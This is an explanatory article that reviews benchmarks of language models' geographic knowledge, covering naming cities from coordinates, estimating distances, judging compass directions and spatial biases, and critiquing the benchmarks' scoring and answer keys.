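GPSBench, a benchmark by Truong and colleagues, measures place knowledge in newer models. It contains 57,800 questions in 17 tasks of 3,400 each. Nine tasks supply coordinates and mainly test calculation, such as converting formats or finding the distance between two points. The other eight require knowledge of real places. In each task, 70% of the questions are for training and development, which leaves 17,340 in total for the final test.

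In one of the eight knowledge tasks, the model sees a pair of coordinates and has to name the city. The researchers also checked whether the answer was in the right province or country. These are the results for eight of the 14 models:

| Model | City | Province or state | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1% | 69.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 61.7% | 85.4% |
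| GPT-5.1 | 12.9% | 61.2% | 81.1% |
| Mistral Large | 10.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 48.9% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 26.4% | 59.4% |

The 14 models got the country right in 59–97% of cases and the city right in 1–23%. The paper's tables are inconsistent about GPT-5.1. One lists city scores of 2.5% for GPT-5.1 and 12.9% for the smaller GPT-5-mini, but two others put GPT-5.1 well ahead, so GPT-5.1's real score is probably 12.9%.

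Most of the models ran with little or no reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Truong and colleagues mention no limit on reasoning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 14, so longer reasoning may explain part of its lead. Reasoning can't explain all the differences in scores, because Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with reasoning switched off. Newer models may do better than any of these.

Many of the wrong answers were larger places nearby. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, the capital of neighbouring Ondo State, about 36 km away. For Villanueva in Colombia, it answered Maicao, in the same province. The paper puts Maicao 50 km away, but the distance calculated from the two towns' coordinates is about 120 km.

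The scoring gives no credit for near misses like these, and the database lists some suburbs as separate cities. The correct answer to one question is Canidelo, a suburb across the river from Porto in Portugal. A model that answered "Porto", whose centre is about 5 km away, would score zero.

Such errors hardly matter for a long flight but can be serious for a short one. An average error in kilometres would show more clearly whether a model's knowledge is good enough for a given route.

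Given a city's name and one of its coordinates, the models got the other coordinate to within 0.1° (at most 11 km) only 8.3% of the time on average. One question paired the name San Diego with a latitude of about 10.3° N, far south of the Californian city, so the model also had to work out which San Diego was meant.

Truong and colleagues conclude that the models have not memorised a database of coordinates. The low scores support this, at least for exact values. But the test marks an answer that is 30 km off as wrong, the same as one on the wrong continent, so it can't show how rough the models' knowledge is.

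### What the noise test can and can't show

If models don't look up exact coordinates, they might have learned something more general about where places are. To test this, Truong and colleagues shifted the coordinates by random amounts, with typical shifts ranging from 10 metres to 1 km. A model that had memorised exact strings of digits should do worse when the digits change.

The shifts had almost no effect. Averaged over the 14 models, moving the coordinates by about 1 km changed accuracy from 80.7% to 81.0% for countries and from 7.4% to 7.0% for cities. The researchers interpret this as a sign of "genuine coordinate understanding".

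The result is evidence against memorised strings, but a shift of 1 km, which changes a coordinate by only about 0.01°, is too small to support the stronger conclusion. A model that confuses towns 36 km apart would not be expected to change its answer when the point moves by 1 km. A model that had memorised rounded values, such as 48.9 and 2.4 for Paris, would also pass the test.

The small differences between noise levels are probably due to chance. Accuracy for provinces rose by 5.5 percentage points when the coordinates were shifted by 10 metres, although noise can't make a place easier to recognise. Each noise level used different cities. Allowing for rounding, the models' city scores on exact coordinates are all multiples of 1/175, which suggests about 175 questions per level. With so few questions, a change of five or six points would not be unusual.

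A better test would move the same points farther, by 10, 50 and 200 km, sometimes across a border, and check whether the model switches to the place that is now closest. A model with a general sense of location should switch at about the right distance, whereas one that relies on a few memorised values should switch erratically.

### Differences between regions

Models named cities correctly more often in some parts of the world than in others. The averages over the 14 models were:

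| Region | City correct |
|---|---|
| North America | 14.7% |
| Western Europe | 11.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 8.3% |
| Oceania | 8.0% |
| South America | 6.7% |
| South-East Asia | 5.9% |
| Middle East | 5.0% |
| Africa | 4.5% |
| East Asia | 3.8% |
| South Asia | 2.6% |

Truong and colleagues attribute the gaps to training text that covers some regions better than others. Their calculation tasks support this explanation. Accuracy varied much less by region when models calculated distances between given coordinates, so the gaps seem to come from knowledge of places rather than arithmetic.

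Other factors besides uneven training text probably contribute. A model that can place a point to within 30 km has many names to choose from where towns are close together, but perhaps only one in a sparsely populated area. This could lower the scores for South Asia even if models were equally accurate at locating points in every region. All the prompts were also in English, and models may identify some Asian cities more accurately in the local language.

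In 2023, Roberts and colleagues found no consistent differences between continents in GPT-4's answers to factual questions. Many of those questions were about whole countries, such as their population or area, so they would not reveal gaps in knowledge of small towns.

### Places that share a name

Models seem very good at telling apart cities with the same name, if we take the GPSBench scores at face value. The benchmark uses 847 names that at least four cities share. Each question gives coordinates and four cities with the same name, and the model has to choose the city at those coordinates. The average score was 99.5%.

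This test is easy because the options also state where each city is, usually by country. To find the right Nawābganj at 26.93° N, 81.20° E, a model only has to recognise that the point is in India.

Users rarely supply coordinates, so the model usually has to infer which place they mean. Bhandari and colleagues had LLaMA-13B complete sentences that began "Albany is near". Its completions named places clustered around Albany, New York, and Albany, California. When the prompt included "New York", almost all the places were near the Albany in that state.

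A similar mix-up occurred in a GPSBench question that listed five places, including Rye, and asked which was furthest from the others. GPT-4.1 took Rye to be the town in southern England and chose Atkarsk in Russia. The expected answer was Rye, because the database entry was for a town of that name in Australia. The question didn't mention Australia, so GPT-4.1's reading was reasonable and the question was at least partly at fault.

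Adding the state or country is the simplest way to distinguish cities that share a name. Airport codes also work if the model knows them. For example, BHX is Birmingham in England and BHM is Birmingham in Alabama.

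## How accurately do language models give the distance between two cities?

Language models give distances much more accurately when the question supplies the cities' coordinates than when it supplies only their names. With coordinates, the model only has to do arithmetic, and the best models available in January 2026 were off by about 0.1%. In a 2023 test that gave only names, GPT-4's average error was between 11% and 52% for 23 of the 24 groups of cities.

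### When the question supplies the coordinates

In GPSBench, each distance question names two places, gives their coordinates and asks for the distance in kilometres. The score is 1 − MAPE, so 99.9% means an average error of 0.1%. These are the results for all 14 models, with the setting that Truong and colleagues used for internal reasoning, the hidden working that some models produce before their visible answer:

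| Model | Score | Internal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | Low |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.9% | Low |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | No limit mentioned |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.5% | Off |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1% | Model has none |
| Qwen3-30B | 97.8% | Off |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | Off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.3% | Off |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.8% | Model has none |
| Mistral Large | 87.2% | Off |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.4% | Low |
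| Mistral Small | 75.3% | Off |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.5% | Off |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2% | Off |

The paper describes these tests as run without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is asked to reason step by step before it answers. The models may still have worked out their answers, because the prompt allowed them to show their working and the limit of 8,192 tokens left plenty of room for it. The three models that scored 99.9% could also reason internally.

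Internal reasoning was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score. Qwen3-235B reached 99.5% with it switched off, while GPT-5-nano reached only 80.4% with it on. The haversine formula takes about six steps, so a capable model can probably score well by writing them out in its visible answer. The scores don't measure how accurate the same models would be if they had to answer immediately with a single number.

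The low scores at the bottom of the table may come from a few very bad answers. The test set has 1,020 questions per task, so 36 answers with an extra zero could produce Qwen3-8B's average error of 31.8% even if the other 984 were perfect. The paper reports no median error, so it is unclear whether this happened.

The paper also gives distance scores by region, which range from 74.6% for Oceania to 83.3% for the Middle East. These don't match the overall average of 90.6% for the 14 models, and the paper doesn't explain why. The regional scores may be the share of answers within the benchmark's 5% tolerance, rather than an average of the errors.

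In another GPSBench task, models pick which of four cities is closest to a fifth. The average score was 59.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5-mini scored 89.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.4% and GPT-5.1 73.3%. One sample question in the paper has only names and another has coordinates, so it is unclear which version the models were given.

The scores suggest that the models were given only the cities' names, not their coordinates. The cities come from all over the world, so the closest one is usually much closer than the others. A model that can calculate distances to within 0.1% should almost always find it if it has the coordinates. Mistral Small scored 0.6%, far below guessing, probably because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

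### A map rebuilt from a model's answers

In an early test of estimating distances from city names, Bhandari and colleagues used LLaMA-13B, the 2023 Meta model whose answers about coordinates varied so much with the prompt. They had it complete sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is" for the 4,278 pairs of 93 cities in the contiguous United States.

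LLaMA-13B's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances, so it usually gave larger numbers for cities that were farther apart. A correlation of 1 means the answers lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the true distances, and 0 means there is no such trend. But correlation is a poor measure of accuracy, since a model that doubled every distance would have a correlation of 1 and an average error of 100%.

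The researchers also checked whether the answers fitted together, using multidimensional scaling, a method that turns a table of distances into positions. If three towns are 300, 400 and 500 km apart, only one shape of triangle fits. With 93 cities and imperfect distances, no arrangement fits exactly, so a program searches for the one with the smallest mismatch. The researchers took each city in turn and followed these steps:

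1. Treat this city's position as unknown and the positions of the other cities as known.
2. Arrange all the cities as points on a flat surface so that the distances between them match the model's answers as closely as possible.
3. Rotate, shift and rescale the arrangement until the known cities lie as close as possible to their true coordinates.
4. Read off the position of the remaining city and measure how far it is from the true one.

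They did this for the whole country and then separately within nine regions. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with other measures of how close two cities are:

| What the map was built from | Mean error, whole country | Mean error, within regions |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 km | 57 km |
| LLaMA-13B's stated distances | 347 km | 177 km |
| How often LLaMA-13B named one city as "near" the other | 751 km | 329 km |
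| How often web text mentions both cities in one sentence | 1,237 km | 426 km |
| Random guesses | 1,440 km | 483 km |

Even with the true distances, the method leaves an error of 190 km. One likely reason is that the third step treats degrees of latitude and longitude as equal in length, although at 40° N a degree of longitude spans only about 85 km and a degree of latitude 111 km. LLaMA-13B's error should therefore be compared with 190 km rather than zero. Its distances closed 87% of the gap between random guesses and true distances for the whole country, but only 72% within regions, which fits the general pattern that short distances are harder.

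The typical error of a single distance could be larger or smaller than 347 km. Each city's position depends on its distances to many others, so some of the errors cancel. The third step also corrects the scale, so a model whose answers were all 30% too high would produce the same map as one whose answers were perfect. The program began its search from the true positions of the known cities, which may have helped it find a good arrangement.

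LLaMA-13B seems unlikely to have relied only on how often cities appear together in text, because a map built from those counts was hardly better than random guesses. But the model may have recalled many of the distances, since many web pages list distances between American cities. The experiment can't distinguish recalled distances from calculated ones.

### GPT-4's errors by continent and city size

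Roberts and colleagues measured the errors directly. They sampled 40 pairs of cities for each continent and population group and asked GPT-4 for the straight-line distances. The prompt asked for a list of numbers and nothing else, so GPT-4 had no room to write out coordinates or a calculation. These are its average relative errors:

| Continent | Under 20,000 people | Under 100,000 | Under 500,000 | Over 500,000 |
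|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17.2% | 19.3% | 12.4% | 14.2% |
| North America | 51.0% | 51.7% | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| South America | 32.0% | 44.5% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| Asia | 33.7% | 27.3% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Africa | 33.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% | 18.3% |
| Oceania | 21.1% | 25.7% | 12.4% | 0.6% |

Averaged over the six continents, the error was about 31% for the smallest towns and 14% for the largest cities. Most of the improvement came between the second and third population groups, at around 100,000 people. The researchers call the performance "mediocre", though the error was far lower than the 152% that shuffled distances gave on another European sample.

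The choice of cities also matters a lot. That other sample consisted of European cities with more than 100,000 people, much like the two right-hand groups in the table, but GPT-4's error was 22.8% on it, compared with 12–14% on those groups. Differences of a few points between continents therefore mean little.

North America has the sharpest drop, from over 50% for the smaller towns to about 12% for the larger ones. This may be partly because many small American towns share a name with towns in other states, and the prompt gave only the country.

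The 0.6% for large cities in Oceania is probably unusual too. Few cities there have more than 500,000 people, so the sample must have come from a few places such as Sydney, Melbourne and Auckland. Web pages often state the distances between these cities, and GPT-4 may have recalled those figures.

### Well-known routes and obscure ones

A handful of examples from 2024 shows how recall can succeed on one route and fail on another. Karimi and Janowicz, in *Exploring challenges of Large Language Models in estimating the distance*, asked ChatGPT for distances between large and small places, mostly in Austria and Iran, and compared the answers with Google Maps:

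| Route | Google Maps, by road | ChatGPT | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna to Salzburg | 295 km | 295 km | 0% |
| Zwettl to Bad Goisern | 211 km | 220 km | 4% |
| Vienna to Feldkirch, Austria | 633 km | 560 km | 12% |
| Vienna to Feldkirch, Alsace | 871 km | 825 km | 5% |
| Tehran to Isfahan | 440 km | 445 km | 1% |
| Kashmar to Kesheh | 895 km | 110 km | 88% |

ChatGPT's answer of 295 km for the distance between Vienna and Salzburg is almost exactly right by road, which is the reference used here. The cities are only about 250 km apart in a straight line, so the same answer would be 18% too high in a test that uses the haversine formula. The match with the road distance suggests that ChatGPT recalled a published figure, because a calculation from coordinates would have given about 250 km.

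The error for Feldkirch in Austria also depends on whether the answer is compared with the road or the straight-line distance. The answer of 560 km is 8% higher than the straight-line distance from Vienna, which is about 520 km, but 12% lower than the road distance.

For Kashmar and Kesheh, two small places in Iran, the answer is wrong whichever reference distance is used. Adding the provinces to the question raised the answer from 110 km to 465 km, still only about half the road distance. Naming the province isn't enough when the model never learned where a place is.

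Karimi and Janowicz conclude that ChatGPT struggles with small towns in both countries. Their Austrian example doesn't support this, since ChatGPT's answer of 220 km from Zwettl to Bad Goisern is only 4% off. The paper gives one pair of small towns per country and doesn't state the ChatGPT version, so its examples illustrate possible errors but can't show how common they are.

### How location errors carry into distances

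If a model works out a distance from its own idea of where the cities are, the error in the distance can't exceed the sum of the two location errors:

error in distance ≤ location error of city A + location error of city B

Suppose the model places each city up to 100 km from its true position. The distance between two cities could then be off by up to 200 km, if the model misplaces them in opposite directions along the line between them. That is 40% of a 500 km trip but only 2% of a 10,000 km one.

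The formula also works in reverse. To be sure that a distance is within 5% of the true value, the two location errors together must not exceed 5% of the trip:

| True distance | Largest error if each city is 100 km off | Location error per city that keeps the distance within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 200 km (40%) | 12.5 km |
| 2,000 km | 200 km (10%) | 50 km |
| 10,000 km | 200 km (2%) | 250 km |

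A model could misplace both cities by 250 km and still pass on a 10,000 km trip, but on a 500 km trip it would have to locate each city almost to the nearest suburb.

The worst case is uncommon, because it requires both errors to lie along the line between the cities. Sideways errors change the distance much less. If the model places one city 100 km to the left of the route and the other 100 km to the right, a 500 km distance becomes about 539 km, or 8% too long. When both errors are 100 km in random directions, the distance is typically off by about 100 km, half the maximum.

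GPT-4's percentage errors are harder to compare between continents because two large Asian cities tend to be farther apart than two large European ones. Equally good knowledge of locations should therefore produce a lower percentage error in Asia, but GPT-4's error was 18.3% in Asia and 14.2% in Europe. Measured in kilometres, the difference between the two errors was probably much larger than these percentages suggest.

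The limit on the error applies only if the model correctly calculates the distance from the two locations. A recalled or invented distance can be wrong by any amount. For example, ChatGPT might place Kashmar roughly correctly and still give the distance as "110 km".

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Recent models can spend far longer on reasoning than GPT-4 did in 2023. In principle, this should help when they are given only the cities' names, because a model can write down the coordinates from memory and then apply the distance formula. But any errors in those coordinates will carry over into the calculated distance.

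*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on geographic questions from 201 countries and territories. About 9,800 of the 46,060 questions are about distance, such as "How far is Mbélé from Bilsem?" Many of the places are villages, shops or pharmacies, which makes the test much harder than one about large cities. A distance counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value, with a slightly wider margin for some short distances.

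Answering from memory, the models got between 12% and 23% of all questions right, less than the 29% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Most of their correct answers were to yes-or-no questions. On the other questions, which include distances but also counts, shapes and map-grid codes, the eight open models scored at most 5.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 11.6%.

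Longer reasoning lowered the overall score for seven of the nine models. It raised the scores of the other two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (from 12.4% to 17.6%) and Gemini 3 Flash (from 22.7% to 24.6%). Böckling and colleagues point out that the correct answers are calculated from map data and don't appear in text, so longer reasoning can't help a model recall them.

The lower scores don't necessarily mean that reasoning made the models' geography worse. The score of gpt-oss-20B fell the most, from 16.5% to 4.5%, but it hit the output limit on 87% of the questions. Qwen3.5-35B declined to answer 84% of the questions when it reasoned, up from 70%. Six of the nine models were more accurate with longer reasoning on the questions they answered, although those questions may have been easier.

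In the direct-answer condition, the two gpt-oss models ran at a low reasoning setting and Gemini 3 Flash at a minimal one. For these three models, the experiment therefore compares a little reasoning with a lot.

*GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue about why more reasoning may not help. It has no separate score for distances, but it tests whether models can recall coordinates, which calculating a distance from city names requires. Qwen3-8B got 39% of the 87 coordinate questions right without reasoning and 43% with it, a difference of only three or four questions. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 14% to 11% with reasoning.

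The much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 72% on the same questions with only a small reasoning budget. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that a model's size strongly affects how much it knows about the world. This is plausible, but gpt-oss-120B and the Qwen models come from different developers and differ in more than size.

The benchmark's other numerical questions don't show whether reasoning improves distance estimates. Reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's median error from about 1,200 to 400 on one set of questions but raised it from 5,700 to 14,100 on another. These sets mix different quantities, such as populations and distances, so one mistake about a population can outweigh many mistakes about distances.

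### The language of the question

Karimi and Janowicz also asked ChatGPT two of their questions in Persian. It gave the distance from Tehran to Isfahan as 455 km in Persian and 445 km in English. For Kashmar to Kesheh, it answered 57 km in Persian and 110 km in English, but both answers were so far off that comparing them means little. Two questions are too few to establish the noticeable bias that the researchers see in these results, especially as ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question.

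Böckling and colleagues ran a far larger comparison, with the same questions in 17 languages. When five of the models answered from memory, the gap between each model's best and worst language was at most 5.7 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B had that largest gap, which is almost a third of its English score of only 18.5%.

These figures cover all question types, and yes-or-no questions account for most of the correct answers. A model could therefore be much worse at distances in one language with little effect on its overall score. The instructions were in English even when the question was not, so someone who writes entirely in Georgian or Urdu might see a larger difference.

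### A late-2026 model with the facts supplied

The newest model in MultiGlobeQA is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Böckling and colleagues gave it 109 questions of all types and the geographic facts needed to answer them, and let it run code. It got 73.4% right. The best of the nine other models on these questions, Qwen3.8-27B, got 52.9%, or 64.2% with longer reasoning.

The 109 questions were harder than the benchmark as a whole, and the models ran in different software, which may account for part of the gap. Because the prompt supplied the facts, the result measures how well Claude Fable 5.1 uses geographic data rather than how well it remembers where places are. It is therefore more comparable to GPT-5.1's 99.9% when given coordinates than to GPT-4's errors when given city names.

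## Do language models know in which direction one city lies from another?

People make systematic mistakes about directions, and language models make some of the same ones. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada, from memory. Most drew it to the north-east, but Reno lies to the north-west, because the Californian coast slants east as it runs south.

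According to *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (1978), people store the relation between two places only if both are in the same larger unit, such as a state. For cities in different states, they fall back on the relation between the states. Nevada lies mostly east of California, so they wrongly conclude that Reno lies east of San Diego. This is called hierarchical bias. Tversky's review *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (1992) reports that new participants made the same errors when they learned invented maps.

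Tversky also describes alignment bias, the tendency to remember neighbouring regions as more neatly lined up than they are. People think of the United States and Europe as lying side by side, although most of Europe is further north. Most participants therefore placed Rome south of Philadelphia and Monaco south of Chicago. Each European city is almost two degrees further north than the American city it was compared with.

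Language models learn from what people write, so they could pick up these mistakes or the simplifications behind them. For example, many texts describe Canada as north of the United States, but few mention that Toronto is further south than Portland, Oregon.

### Fourteen questions for three models

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2. They asked each model 14 questions, ten times each, starting a new conversation every time. They told the models to answer with only the "intercardinal direction" (north-east, south-east, south-west or north-west) from one city to another.

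The researchers expected seven of the questions to trigger a bias. The models gave this many correct answers out of ten:

| From – to | Accepted answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Delaware – Philadelphia | North-east | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego – Reno | North-west | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis – Milwaukee | North-east | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tijuana – San Antonio | South-east | 3 | 1 | 0 |
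| Portland, Oregon – Toronto | South-east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco – Chicago | South-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome – Philadelphia | South-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 scored 33% on these questions and 86% on the other seven. The gap was wider for GPT-3.5 (16% and 86%) and Llama-2 (7% and 89%).

These percentages are based on very few questions. GPT-4 was either always right or always wrong on 12 of the 14, so asking each one ten times added little information. Its 86% means it got six of seven questions right. The overall scores in the paper are slightly too low. GPT-4 gave 83 correct answers out of 140, or 59%, but the paper reports 55.3%. Dividing by 150 instead of 140 reproduces the published figure for all three models.

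### Which way is Toronto from Portland?

A larger problem is that "the direction from Portland to Toronto" has two reasonable meanings. It can mean the initial bearing, which is the compass direction in which the great-circle route leaves Portland, or the constant bearing of the rhumb line between the two cities. Bearings run clockwise from north, so east is 90° and south is 180°.

With the symbols of the haversine formula, the initial bearing is:

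initial bearing = atan2( sin Δλ · cos φ₂, cos φ₁ · sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ · cos φ₂ · cos Δλ )

The first term measures how far the path heads east and the second how far it heads north. The function atan2 turns the two into an angle. For Portland (45.5202° N, 122.6742° W) and Toronto (43.6532° N, 79.3832° W):

1. Δλ = −79.3832° − (−122.6742°) = 43.2910°.
2. The eastward term is 0.6857 × 0.7235 = 0.4961.
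3. The northward term is 0.4837 − 0.3758 = 0.1079.
4. atan2(0.4961, 0.1079) ≈ 78°.

A rhumb line is straight on a Mercator map, so its bearing comes from the map's stretched latitude, ψ (psi):

rhumb-line bearing = atan2( Δλ, ψ₂ − ψ₁ ), where ψ = ln tan(45° + φ/2)

Δλ must be in radians, which makes it 0.7556. Portland has ψ₁ = 0.8943 and Toronto has ψ₂ = 0.8485, so ψ₂ − ψ₁ = −0.0458. The bearing is atan2(0.7556, −0.0458), or about 93°.

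The great circle therefore leaves Portland slightly north of east, while the rhumb line runs slightly south of east. The great circle climbs to almost 47° N, then curves south and reaches Toronto on a bearing of about 109°. It is about 40 km shorter than the rhumb line.

Fulman and colleagues accept only "southeast" as the direction from Portland to Toronto, and the angles in their appendix closely match rhumb lines. Using rhumb lines is natural, since Toronto is both further south and further east than Portland. But the question doesn't specify them, and "northeast", the most common answer marked wrong, is correct for the initial bearing. With eight compass points to choose from, both methods would give "east", because the initial bearing is 78° and the rhumb line bearing is 93°.

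Two of the transatlantic questions, Monaco to Chicago and Rome to Philadelphia, have the same problem. The great circles start at about 305° and 301° respectively, both north-west, while the rhumb lines run at about 268°, just south of west. The accepted answer is "southwest" and the most common wrong answer was "northwest". Using eight compass points wouldn't fix this, because the rhumb lines would count as west and the great circles would still start north-west.

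The models probably didn't work out great circles, because the prompt left no room for a calculation. All three also answered "northwest" every time for Lisbon to New York, which is correct by either definition. They would get the same scores if they simply answered "northwest" for any trip from Europe to the United States.

These three questions make a large difference to the results. The table shows each model's score on the bias-prone questions, first as published, then without the three disputed ones, and finally with the initial bearing as the standard. The final scores are upper limits, because they assume that every wrong answer to the disputed questions was the most common one:

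| Model | As published | Without the three | By initial bearing | Other seven questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33% | 58% | up to 76% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 28% | up to 59% | 86% |
| Llama-2 | 7% | 13% | up to 50% | 89% |

All three models still do worse on the bias-prone questions, but GPT-4's gap could shrink from 53 percentage points to 10.

### Errors that survive either definition

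Some answers are wrong however one measures direction:

| From – to | Initial bearing | Rhumb line | Most common wrong answer | Models wrong in most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego – Reno | 343° | 343° | North-east | GPT-4, Llama-2 |
| Tijuana – San Antonio | 96° | 101° | North-east | All three |
| Memphis – Milwaukee | 11° | 12° | North-west | GPT-3.5, Llama-2 |
| New York – Quito | 187° | 186° | South-east | GPT-4 |

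The first three errors fit hierarchical bias. Nevada is mostly east of California, Texas is north of most of Mexico, and Wisconsin is mostly west of Tennessee.

Fulman and colleagues class New York to Quito as a question without a suspected bias, but GPT-4's wrong answer, "southeast", fits the same pattern. Most of South America lies east of most of North America, so a model that relied on the positions of the continents would give that answer. Quito is about four degrees further west than New York. If this question is counted as bias-prone, GPT-4 answered all six remaining questions without a suspected bias correctly. This strengthens the case for a bias, although the three disputed questions weaken it.

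Fulman and colleagues suggest that models rely on associations in text rather than coordinates. They point out that GPT-4 could print the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still give the wrong direction. That example is weak because the answer is wrong under only one definition of direction, and San Diego and Reno would be a better test.

Asking which of two cities is further west avoids the ambiguity, because only their longitudes matter. A companion paper, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models*, put four such questions to GPT-4. It chose San Diego over Fresno all ten times, although Fresno is further west. It correctly chose San Francisco over Los Angeles only five times out of ten. The researchers say the experiment is not a statistically valid assessment.

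Truong and colleagues later tested GPT-4.1 on the companion paper's 22 questions. It scored 70% on the ten questions about hierarchical bias and 50% on the four about alignment, close to GPT-4's 75% and 50%. Adding coordinates to the prompt raised both GPT-4.1 scores to 100%. The paper's example question, "Is Toronto northeast or northwest of Portland?", leaves out the answer that the original study accepts.

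On the other eight questions, about which city is closer or further west, GPT-4.1 scored 0% whether or not it was given coordinates. Truong and colleagues suspect that a deeper limit on spatial reasoning is the cause. A scoring error seems more likely, because comparing two longitudes is easy and GPT-4 had answered three of the eight correctly every time.

### Directions in newer models

GPSBench, the benchmark by Truong and colleagues, tests directions on a much larger scale. One task supplies coordinates and asks for the initial bearing in degrees, so the definition is clear. Two others ask for north, south, east or west, one with coordinates and the other with only the cities' names. These are the scores for eight of the 14 models:

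| Model | Bearing in degrees, from coordinates | One of four directions, from coordinates | One of four directions, from names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 70.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.8% | 46.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 69.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 47.5% | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 58.1% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.7% | 70.8% | 87.2% |
| Mistral Large | 56.7% | 57.6% | 47.5% |
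| Qwen3-8B | 45.1% | 32.4% | 35.1% |

The best models can clearly calculate a bearing. The paper mentions both a tolerance of 5° and a percentage error, so its scoring method is less clear. Percentage error makes little sense for bearings, because an answer of 359° is only 2° from a true bearing of 1° but has a percentage error of 35,800%.

The four-direction scores are surprisingly low, because GPT-5.1 calculates bearings almost perfectly and should be able to round one to the nearest of four directions. Guessing would give 25%.

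The paper's answer key seems to be faulty, judging by one of its sample questions. The question asks for the direction from a point at 0.06° N, 34.29° E to one at 40.25° N, 8.39° W, and the accepted answer is "West". The initial bearing is about 321° and the rhumb line runs at about 316°, both closer to north than to west. "West" is correct only if degrees of longitude and latitude are compared directly, since the points differ by 42.7° in longitude and 40.2° in latitude. A shortened version of the question elsewhere in the paper swaps the two points but still gives "West", although the second point then lies to the south-east.

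A single sample can't show how many answers in the key are wrong, but if many are, the scores for questions with only city names are unreliable too. Those scores also differ from the benchmark's other results on place knowledge. The models were best at naming North American cities from their coordinates, yet their direction score there was 48.1%, lower than in eight of the other nine regions.

Four options can't fit every pair of places, even if the answer key is correct. *DATUM* (2026) reproduces a question, with the same four options, about the direction of the Little Mermaid statue from Copenhagen's central station. The statue is about 2.2 km north and 2.2 km east of the station. OpenAI's GPT-4o worked out from the coordinates that the statue lay to the north and east, but it had to pick one option and chose "North".

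Two other benchmarks avoid some of these problems. *UrbanGeoEval* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) supplies coordinates of places within a city and deducts more points for larger errors. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) covers directions between British electoral wards and includes negated statements, such as that one ward is not north of another. A model that accepts both a statement and its negation is inconsistent under any definition of direction.

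### Directions without real places

A model might also fail because it can't reason about compass directions, even when the question requires no knowledge of geography. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,760 questions about invented scenes. In one question, a person walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model has to say in which direction the lake lies. The answer is west, whichever way the person is walking.

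OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, did best, with 92% of its answers correct. Guessing among eight directions would get 12.5%. Nearly all the models were better at the four main directions than at those in between, such as south-west. Fulman and colleagues asked only for in-between directions, so some of the errors in their study may reflect this difficulty rather than poor knowledge of geography.

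High scores on such questions may not always come from reasoning. GPT-4.5 answered every question correctly for five of the six types of scene and none correctly for the sixth, which made Cohn and Blackwell suspect that its training data included the benchmark.

In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) showed how a model can learn the answers as a pattern. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, only on the lake questions and then asked it about a person walking along the shore of an island. Every time they asked for the direction of the sea, it gave the exact opposite of the right answer. On the east shore of a lake the water is to the west, but on the east shore of an island it is to the east.

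## Do language models contain a map of the world?

Researchers can read the approximate latitude and longitude of a place from the internal activity of some language models. It is less clear whether the models use this information when they answer questions. The main tests with real places used Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, and smaller models, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of late 2026.

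### How text can carry geography

A model trained only on text has no maps to learn from, but a place's location affects what people write about it. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but are often mentioned together because a bridge connects them. Other towns are mentioned together because they share a municipality or suffer the same natural disaster. Many thousands of such mentions could add up to a rough map. The geographer Waldo Tobler described the general pattern in his first law of geography in 1970: "near things are more related than distant things".

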